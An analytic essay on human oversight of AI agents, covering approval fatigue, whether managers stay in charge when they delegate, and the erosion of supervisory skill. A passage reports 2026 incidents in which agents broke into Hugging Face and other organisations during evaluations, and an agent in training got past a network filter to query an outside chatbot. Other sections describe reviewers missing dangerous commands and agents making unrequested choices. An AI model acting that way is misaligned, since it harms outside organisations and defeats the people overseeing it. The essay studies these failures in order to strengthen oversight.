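Anthropic interprets the first two findings as a change of strategy as users learn to delegate. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

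The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer correct the agent by refusing an action, so some of their interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

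A rising interruption rate doesn't show which of the two readings is correct. Suppose 6 of every 100 turns need correcting when users are new, and they catch 5 of them. Experienced users attempt harder work, so 20 of every 100 turns need correcting, and they catch 9. The interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent with experience, but the share of problems caught falls from 83 to 45 per cent. Real interruptions also aren't all corrections. In Anthropic's sample, 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

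To separate skilled delegation from complacency, a researcher would need someone other than the user or the agent to judge which turns required intervention. She could then follow the same people over several months, on tasks of similar difficulty, and see whether the share of problems they caught rose or fell. If it held steady while they approved fewer actions, they would have learned to delegate. The public data don't include these measurements.

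Data from code reviews come closer, because they follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly assessed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient.

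Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is weak, because a reviewer who inspects better code just as closely will find less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved, which they may well have done after updates during 2025.

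### Approval fatigue

The evidence for inattention is stronger when an agent asks permission for one small action after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading them. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they engage more with decisions about direction than with individual commands.

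The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automated checker, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

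A person would have caught few of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused six of those, or about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands it missed were also harder for people to spot.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The experiment may make people look worse than they are, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. The account doesn't include the checker's false-alarm rate in this experiment. Even so, 13.6 per cent is so low that an organisation shouldn't rely on routine approvals without testing them, and Anthropic still recommends human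 review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make people careful about approving actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61 per cent of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Yet an action such as deleting a file or exposing a password can do damage that leaves no trace in the code.

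Poor review can result from uninformative requests as well as from tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the request was uninformative. A prompt to run a set-up script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Even a well-rested reviewer can't judge that request without seeing which files the command would change.

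Asking a person to review more actions can therefore make the work less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In an invented example, an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. A filter sends the manager the 20 that look riskiest, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she stops six of those. If she has to approve all 500, she sees every dangerous action but may be so used to clicking "approve" that she stops only two. The best number to send her depends on how quickly real people tire and how good the filter is, neither of which can be determined from the model.

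Fatigue can also distort what software learns about her. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a deadline, so a system that uses past approvals to predict what she wants could count those she gave out of exhaustion as consent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks that wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries.

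### The effort of deciding well

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) compare someone using an AI system to a manager delegating to a team. The user has to know what she wants, divide the work into suitable parts and judge how far to trust her own assessment of the result. She also has to decide whether using the system is worth the effort. These demands are metacognitive, meaning that they require her to monitor and control her own thinking as well as the work.

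Tankelevitch and colleagues rely mainly on earlier research, so their argument identifies sources of effort but doesn't measure how much effort each one adds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* gives the argument some support. Most developers in its survey said that agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. Mitchell and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to users trying to do their own work while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

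People often judge whether something is right by how easily they process it, and ease is frequently a reliable sign. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* explains that in hurried reasoning, the fluency of a person's own answers can create an illusion of correctness. A manager who decides within seconds to continue a project may feel confident because the answer came easily, without having considered the alternatives.

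### Can a model choose the next step?

An AI system might make some of these decisions better than a person would. Anthropic tested this with its own models, using 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. It gave various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, available by April 2026, won 64 per cent.

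The result depends heavily on how the sessions were selected. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had taken a detour, so every human choice in the set had room for improvement. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that won 64 per cent of comparisons at detours and 20 per cent elsewhere would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's choices were detours.

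The judging may also have favoured the models. The judge could see where the human's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any faults in it stayed hidden. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment, and uses it mainly to compare models with each other. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is therefore evidence that models are getting better at spotting a way out of trouble. It doesn't show that they choose better than researchers in general, or that they would know when a researcher was about to go wrong.

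Agents can be useful without taking over all of these decisions. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that people and agents should share them when agents learn new skills. They say that procedures people fix in advance stop fitting as the agent improves or meets new kinds of task. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager did better when it chose what to learn next than when it followed a curriculum designed by an expert, though its method of learning stayed as its designers had set it.

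A similar division could work at the clinics. The agent could choose which records to search next and ask when it was unsure, while the manager decided whether to spend more, give the agent more freedom or end the project. The manager's decisions affect patients and the use of public money, so the case for having people frame the problem applies to these decisions too.

### When a company stops

In 2026, two AI companies decided to stop some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August, it said in *Improving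 our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

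## Whether the three functions keep a person in charge

OpenAI's condition for resuming training involves all three functions. Someone has to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard, someone has to check whether the new safeguards meet that standard, and someone has to allow the training to restart. Inadequate safeguards could pass if the standard is poor or the check is careless, and whoever allows the restart would then be relying on a misleading result.

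Other AI-assisted work depends on the same sequence. The way the problem is framed supplies the criteria for the evaluation. The evaluation informs the decision to continue, change course or stop, and that decision can lead to reconsidering how the problem is framed.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the clinics' manager had never rewritten her brief. Her aim is still to reduce missed appointments, and her measure is the booking system's count. To evaluate the automated calls, she pays an outside auditor to recount the missed appointments, and the auditor confirms that they have fallen from 900 to 600. So she extends the calls for a year and lets the agent change them without asking her. The agent adds an option to cancel by pressing a key.

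| Per 10,000 appointments | Before the calls | With the calls | With one-key cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 900 | 600 | 400 |
| Cancelled too late to refill | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Patients seen | 9,100 | 9,150 | 9,100 |

Missed appointments have fallen by more than half, but the clinics see exactly as many patients as at the start. The auditor counted correctly, and it was reasonable to extend a scheme that seemed to work. The manager's mistake was in how she framed the problem, and the careful steps that followed only made her more confident in that framing.

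When results are good, people seldom reconsider how they framed the problem, so she also needs evidence from outside that framing. A receptionist who remarks that the waiting room is as quiet as ever could help her more than the auditor did.

Framing the problem well won't help her if the evidence comes too late. If the contract for the calls renews on the first of the month and the attendance figures arrive on the tenth, she will have paid for another month before she knows whether the previous month's calls worked.

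### Two other ways to divide the job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor an AI system, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene. In one example, an AI tool examines head scans for bleeding. A radiologist notices a wrong result, judges that it endangers the patient and overrides it. Other people run the same loop more slowly. A safety officer looks for patterns of error across many scans, and a compliance officer can require the developer to retrain the tool.

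*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) divides its subject into nine parts. Activity, Actor and Authority cover what needs doing, who does it and who may make each decision. Awareness, Accountability and Adaptability cover who gets which information, how the group examines and resolves each contribution, and when to change the arrangement. Achievement, Attribution and Assurance cover how well the arrangement performs, whether its design explains that performance, and how strong the evidence is.

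| Question | Three functions | Gaube and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the work for? | Problem framing | Mostly taken as given | An activity that someone has authority over |
| Is the result good? | External evaluation | Monitor; assess risk | Accountability |
| What happens next? | Meta-level control | Decide; intervene | Authority; Adaptability |
| Who does which part? | Not covered | Real-time, systemic and compliance layers | Actor; Authority |
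| Who needs which information? | Only as evidence for evaluation | Conditions for successful monitoring | Awareness |
| Does the oversight itself work? | Not covered | Less frequent and less severe harm | Achievement; Attribution; Assurance |

The three-part list covers what a person has to decide but little about the organisation around her. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found two official overseers and a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. Each could be competent at all three functions and still not perform them because she assumed the other was doing so.

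The loop has the opposite gap. It is meant to reduce harm, so it could work perfectly at the clinics while the agent pursued an aim nobody had chosen. The nine-part framework covers the most, but it is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it in real scientific settings.

### The argument for delegating all the execution

The claim that the three functions are enough rests on a short argument:

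1. A person has directing authority over a piece of work if she settles its aims, the verdict on its results, and whether it continues.
2. Problem framing settles the aims, external evaluation settles the verdict, and meta-level control settles whether the work continues.
3. Execution settles none of these.
4. Therefore, a person who performs the three functions can delegate all the execution and stay in charge.

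The opening premise is close to a definition if "settles" means having actual influence as well as the right to decide. But it assumes that one person settles everything. If the health service's board sets the aim, an auditor gives the verdict and the manager decides whether to go on, the organisation may be in charge of the work even though no individual in it is. The other premises have more serious problems.

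### Choices buried in the execution

An Asian student asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists this among cases in which a system did more than the user asked. The student thought she was delegating some retouching, but the tool also determined what a professional should look like.

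*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that vague requests give an agent more discretion over how it carries out the task. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on underspecified tasks, found that they followed constraints less closely when these were unclear and seldom asked for clarification. Users may not notice the choices an agent makes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites research in which users missed consequential design choices that models made when drawing charts.

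At the clinics, the agent must decide when to telephone patients. Suppose daytime calls would bring in 100 more patients, mostly retired people, and evening calls would bring in 80, mostly people with jobs who have missed appointments before. Both options meet every constraint in the manager's brief. The agent chooses daytime because the manager's main criterion is the number of patients seen. In stating her goal, however, she also mentioned patients who often miss appointments, and she might have accepted 20 fewer patients to reach them. The log will record this choice only as a change in calling hours.

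A better brief would help. *AM-Bench* recommends that users specify which data an agent may use, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, and say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or a change already made. It doesn't test whether this works. But no brief can anticipate every choice, so the premise that carrying out a task involves no decisions about its aims is false. The argument needs the weaker premise that the manager can discover such choices and reverse them before they do much damage. She could ask the agent to report any decision that affects which patients benefit, and check a sample of its settings herself.

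### What the work teaches

Execution also produces knowledge. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that searching for a research method teaches researchers about their subject, and that they can verify only methods they understand. It also argues that how much a researcher can delegate depends on where the understanding comes from. In a systematic review, it comes mainly from combining the findings, so software can retrieve and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so handing it to an AI system changes the research.

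Only some of the work of reducing missed appointments teaches people about the problem. Nobody learns much by sending 10,000 text messages, but a receptionist who rings patients may hear from several that the last bus now leaves before the afternoon clinic ends. An agent might record the same calls as "cancelled, other reason". The manager needs to know about the bus to frame the problem properly, but she may not know enough to ask about it. Licklider spent hours making data comparable before his few seconds of insight, and that work may have contributed to the insight.

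The manager doesn't have to make all the calls to learn this. She could listen to twenty of them or ask the receptionists. But then a person is still doing a small part of the execution, so the conclusion has to be that she can delegate nearly all of it.

### Accepting the agent's answer

The premise that the three functions determine the work's aims, how its results are judged and whether it continues has a different weakness. A manager can perform each function by accepting a suggestion, as the manager did when she approved the agent's aim and target along with its plan.

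Her decision may also depend on which options the agent offers, as it did for the manager with only a veto. In Co-Scientist, a research system that Zheng and colleagues discuss, a human scientist chooses which hypotheses to test in experiments, but AI agents have already generated and ranked them. Besides the knowledge and the power to refuse that Sterz and colleagues require, Zheng and colleagues want anyone who approves a recommendation to see the objections to it and be able to request further checks or refer it to someone else.

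Heidari and Mohseni's paper shows how hard it is to tell whether a person is still in charge. According to its disclosure statement, Claude suggested the wording of the paper's central definition and of its test for what researchers may delegate, and Heidari adopted it with minor changes. She had written the thesis, outline and first draft without AI, so she could judge the wording against her own position. That is a good reason to think she remained in charge, but a reader can't confirm it from the finished text.

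They accept that nobody can observe whether a person really chose a hypothesis that an AI system had ranked first. They would instead hold a named researcher responsible for the choice, require her to give reasons for it, and give her real authority to reject the system's proposals. Other people can check her reasons in a talk or an examination. This rules out a researcher who can't explain her own project, but an articulate one could still defend a question she would never have doubted. It would also be useful to ask her which of the system's proposals she rejected, and why.

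The form of the AI's help also matters. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to invent new uses for car sensors. Some had a language model that rewrote their ideas, some had one that asked questions or made suggestions, some used an ordinary chatbot, and a control group worked without AI. Rewriting substantially improved the ideas, as judged by car industry experts, but it made them more alike across participants and reduced participants' sense of ownership. Questions and suggestions also improved quality, without either drawback. A second experiment on product ideas, with 640 participants, supported these findings. Feeling ownership of an idea is not the same as having authority over it, but when different people's ideas become more alike, the model has probably supplied more of the content.

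### No single handover

The argument describes a person's authority at one moment, and she can lose it over a year without ever deciding to give it up. Suppose the manager begins by approving every change to the calls. When these go well, she approves only changes to the wording. Later the agent drafts the quarterly targets, because it has the figures to hand, and she signs them. If each month she hands over a tenth of the decisions she still makes, she will make 28 per cent of them after a year. (The count doesn't show which decisions mattered most.)

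Each step may be sensible, and Zheng and colleagues themselves expect people to delegate more once an agent has proved reliable at a task. But people can also pay less attention for worse reasons. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* monitored agents more or less closely depending on trust, time and fatigue. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* adds that a more autonomous agent may return control only after consequential actions have begun or finished. When the manager then decides whether to continue, she has less left to decide than she thinks.

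Zheng and colleagues propose that an organisation record every change in who may decide what, and require someone with the proper authority to approve each one. The manager could then use the record to compare her role with what it was a year ago, since the changes in a single month would rarely be enough to alarm her.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the stated one. A manager can delegate almost all the execution and stay in charge as long as she learns about the work from other sources, can find and undo the choices made in it, has her own reasons for what she accepts, and periodically reviews everything she has delegated.

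### Do people make the results worse?

Someone could accept all this and still object that keeping a person in charge leads to worse work. The first evidence for this objection came from earlier AI systems, most of which made predictions or classified things. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI to people working alone, and also to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

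Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 420 almost entirely different papers.

| Average difference (*g*) | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people in both reviews, but on average the person and AI together did worse than whichever of them was stronger alone. In the 2024 review, the combination scored 0.27 below the stronger one on tasks with fixed options to choose from. It scored 0.19 above on tasks where people had to create something, although that gain could be due to chance.

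The result also depended on who was better at the task. When the person was better, people working with AI beat both alone by 0.46, but when the AI system was better, they fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI system again scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The 2024 review suggests that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

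The newer review has some weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 measurements included the AI system working alone. AI agents found, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Still, the pattern has persisted through a change of technology, and it's a good reason not to have the manager overrule individual predictions that the agent makes better than she does.

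It is a much weaker reason to take the three functions away from her. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision on each case after seeing the AI system's input. The researchers had chosen the task and the measure of success, so the results can't show whether people should make those choices. The findings may even support the division of labour proposed here, since the 2026 review found that people and AI systems did better together when they handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn, however, that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

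### Letting the AI system coordinate

*Human Tool* draws a bolder conclusion from the 2024 review. If people are the weaker partner, the AI system should divide up the work and call on them only for what they do better, such as stating preferences or authorising a decision. Tang, Peng and colleagues tested this with 32 people, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each participant worked once with a system that led and once with the same model, GPT-4o, as an ordinary assistant. When the system led, the average accuracy of the travel plans rose from about 73 to 87 per cent. The stories also improved, and writing them took less mental effort.

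The sessions lasted 15 minutes, and the experimenters set the tasks and the scoring. The system that led also asked better-timed questions and offered more guidance, so the questions may have contributed as much to the improvement as the leadership did. Maier and colleagues found that a model could improve people's ideas by asking them questions while they kept the lead.

Tang and colleagues say that calling people "tools" implies no loss of human authority. In their design, each person's profile lists the decisions that need their approval. This protects them if they wrote the list and can interrupt at any time. But the system decides when to ask about everything else, so they may not get a say in those decisions. Some participants reported feeling "carried along", and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints.

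### Direction without superior performance

Heidari and Mohseni assume, for the sake of argument, that AI systems are more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They still think people should direct science. They argue that one of its aims is a lasting, shared human understanding of the world that serves human ends. A society that can act on the world without understanding it can't contest or correct what it is doing, so it doesn't govern itself.

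Heidari and Mohseni argue that people form their values partly by debating what to pursue, and would lose that process if an AI system chose research questions for them, even one that knew their values well enough to do so. They compare this to an election whose result a system could predict with certainty. Announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

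The analogy fits major public choices better than the choice of calling hours, and Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate many routine choices. The analogy also supports direction by a community, and the clinics' manager may not belong to it. Nobody elected her, so her decision about whom to put first has this kind of authority only if she answers to the people who use and pay for the health service.

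People can also die if human direction delays a cure. Heidari and Mohseni would reduce this harm by letting doctors use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In an emergency, they would let AI systems carry out and interpret the research alone, if the public or its representatives agreed and people still set the goals. They concede that some harm would remain, because money spent on understanding results that already work can't go towards finding new ones. Their argument will not persuade a reader who cares only about the number of cures.

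Their position also requires more than the three functions. They would allow researchers to delegate a task only if the scientific community keeps the skills to explain, defend and contest the results. People who had lost those skills could still vote on what to study, but they would have to take the answers on trust.

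## Supervisory skill and the ways it is lost

A manager can keep all her authority over an agent's work and still get worse at using it. The clinics' manager realized that the fall in missed appointments was misleading because she knew, from years of running clinics, that a last-minute cancellation also leaves the slot empty. If the agent handles the bookings for the next five years, she may stop thinking of this, and her successor may never learn it.

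### What each function requires

To frame a problem well, the manager has to notice what a request leaves out and think of other problems that could cause the same complaint. She needs to know why patients miss appointments and who would lose under each scheme. To evaluate a result, she has to know which mistakes are likely, where to find evidence the agent didn't supply, and how faulty work differs from sound work. For meta-level control, she needs a sense of how long such work usually takes and how often stalled projects recover, and she has to know how far to trust her own estimates.

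Some of these skills get much more practice and feedback than others. A reviewer may judge a hundred items in a day and hear about some of her mistakes within a week. The manager frames the problem of missed appointments perhaps once a year, and she may never find out whether a different frame would have served patients better. If her framing got worse, she would have little to judge it against.

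### Atrophy and its look-alikes

Atrophy is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, rather than through illness, for example. A person's skill has atrophied only if she would now do worse than she once did on equally hard cases, without the aid, even when rested, informed and trying.

Unaided performance is how well a supervisor does the supervisory task without the AI aid. Performance with or without the aid can be poor for reasons other than skill atrophy.

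| What has happened | Example at the clinics | Why it isn't atrophy |
|---|---|---|
| She never acquired the skill | A manager who arrived after the agent has never analysed attendance and can't do it | She had no skill to lose |
| Automation bias | The manager passes a faulty patient list because the agent marked it as checked | She would find the fault in the same list without the mark |
| She has lost track of the situation | Back from leave, she misreads the figures because she doesn't know that the agent changed its calling hours | She reads them correctly once somebody tells her |
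| Fatigue | She overlooks a double booking at the end of a long day | She would catch it the next morning |
| A changed threshold for raising alarms | She used to query 80 of every 100 faulty bookings and 20 of every 100 sound ones, and now queries 60 and 8 | She misses more faults but raises fewer false alarms, and tells the two apart about as well as before |
| Harder cases | The agent now settles the simple bookings and sends her the odd ones, and her success rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent | She would always have got about 70 per cent of the odd ones right |

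In the example of the changed threshold, the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.7 both before and after the change. Sensitivity measures how well she separates faulty work from sound work, regardless of how readily she raises an alarm.

One of these problems, deferring to the agent, can cause supervisory skill to atrophy. If the manager defers to the agent's marks for a year, she gets no practice at finding faults and may lose the ability to find them.

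### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of how automation erodes the skill it depends on. Her short paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) was mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched over automatic controls. The central argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate what they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate.
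2. Most of what remains is watching the system and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over demands more skill than running the plant normally, because something has already gone wrong.
4. Skill depends on use. An operator's hand control gets clumsier without practice, and she quickly recalls only the knowledge she often needs. She also learns how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.
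5. Automation therefore removes the practice that would have prepared her for the work it leaves her.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The operators of automated plants in her day had once run such plants by hand, and she worried that their successors would lack that experience.

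She treated separately two other difficulties that more practice at running the plant by hand would not solve. People can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process before they can control it, and operators used to come in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get one.

Her paper is an argument and doesn't measure how fast anyone's skill declines. Someone supervising an AI agent may also be in a worse position than her operators. They usually had an alarm to alert them when they had to take over, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep reporting success. The clinics' manager then needs her skill even to notice that something is wrong.

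### How skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled earlier studies of people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size takes the average person down to about the 8th percentile of the original scores. Skills declined more on tasks that were cognitive or demanded accuracy than on tasks that were physical or demanded speed. Judging an agent's report is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade faster.

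The rate of loss probably doesn't apply to supervisors, because it comes from people who stopped practising altogether, often soon after training. The clinics' manager has years of experience and still does some of the work.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they routinely supervise automation and occasionally have to fly without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

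In Casner and colleagues' study of 16 pilots, those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the cognitive tasks. Staying engaged may preserve the skill, but less skilled pilots may also find it harder to stay engaged. The study was small, and it tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so it had no earlier results for comparison.

Hand-flying skill may be less durable than their results suggest. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience or time since flight school. Years of experience apparently don't make up for a lack of recent practice, at least in that manoeuvre.

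### Why a sensible organisation might let skill go

Gan and Gan show with a mathematical model that an organisation could lose skill by making a reasonable choice, and not only through the carelessness that Bainbridge's argument could suggest.

In the model, human reviewers and an automated checker look for one kind of error. The checker sometimes breaks down. The reviewers' skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training, which take effect only later. The organisation foresees all of this and bears the full harm of every error that gets through. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost, including that harm.

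The evidence for spotting an error comes from three sources, which add up when Gan and Gan express them in terms of sensitivity:

d′² = 0.25 + *K* + *C*

The 0.25 stands for what people can see without special training, *K* for the reviewers' trained skill and *C* for the checker. If reviewers raise false alarms on 5 per cent of sound work, the share of errors they detect is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d′ − 1.645.

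Gan and Gan compare organisations with checkers of different quality after a long period without a breakdown. The organisation with the weakest checker (*C* = 2.25) keeps a skill level of 5.12, while the one with the strongest (*C* = 16) keeps only 0.48 and has stopped routine practice. The table shows the share of errors detected at each level of skill.

| State of the checker | Skill of 5.12 | Skill of 0.48 |
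|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker, working | 86.8% | 53% |
| Strongest checker, working | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Either checker, just broken down | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The formula gives the figures of 53 and 99.9 per cent for combinations that neither organisation chooses, and they explain why the organisations choose as they do. With the weakest checker, the extra skill raises detection by about 34 percentage points. With the strongest, it adds little more than half a point, so most of the money spent on it would be wasted while the checker works. The extra skill adds over 50 points when the checker breaks down, but the organisation weights that benefit by how often it expects a breakdown.

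A better checker therefore raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent while it works, but lowers detection at the start of a breakdown from 75.0 to 21.5 per cent. These values are simulated, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

On average, the organisation with the strongest checker still does better. Over a long run of working and broken periods, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organisation with the weakest checker. During breakdowns it does worse, missing 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. It starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and after ten periods it detects 71.5 per cent of errors, only about 6 points less than the other organisation. An organisation that cares only about its average has no reason to give up the strongest checker, but one that can't tolerate a short period with many missed errors should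 choose a weaker one.

Organisations have a stronger incentive to let supervisory skill decline when others bear some of the harm from errors. With a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears all the harm detects 50 per cent of errors at the start of a breakdown, compared with 23 per cent for one that bears 30 per cent of the harm. A health service whose patients lose time because of its mistakes would be closer to the second case.

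The central assumption is that checkers and human skill are substitutes, so a better checker reduces the benefit of additional skill while it is working. In the model, this always holds if reviewers are allowed to raise false alarms on more than about 2.3 per cent of sound work. Under a stricter limit, it can fail when the detection rate is below one half, because the checker and human skill may then make each other more useful.

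The assumption can also fail for reasons outside the model. If only an expert can interpret the checker's warnings, a better checker may make experts more valuable. If reviewers and the checker tend to miss the same errors, their evidence doesn't add together in the way the formula requires.

### Did doctors get worse at finding growths?

The most direct evidence of people doing worse without an AI aid comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool, which marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, was from then on switched on for some days and off for others.

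They compared colonoscopies performed without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

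The patients and the workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without the tool, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. For over a third of the patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination.

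The largest falls were at the two centres that had done best beforehand. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Results with the tool also suggest that something besides skill changed. In the later period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, one might expect the tool to make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may exaggerate the benefit of such tools by comparing them with doctors whose unaided work has already got worse.

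Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors' skills may not have atrophied. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. They had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, so they couldn't separate carelessness from lost ability. They also dismiss the possibility that skills drifted for unrelated reasons, arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same argument counts against a rapid loss of skill from using the tool.

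It isn't clear how much the fall mattered for patients either. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

### Later colonoscopy studies

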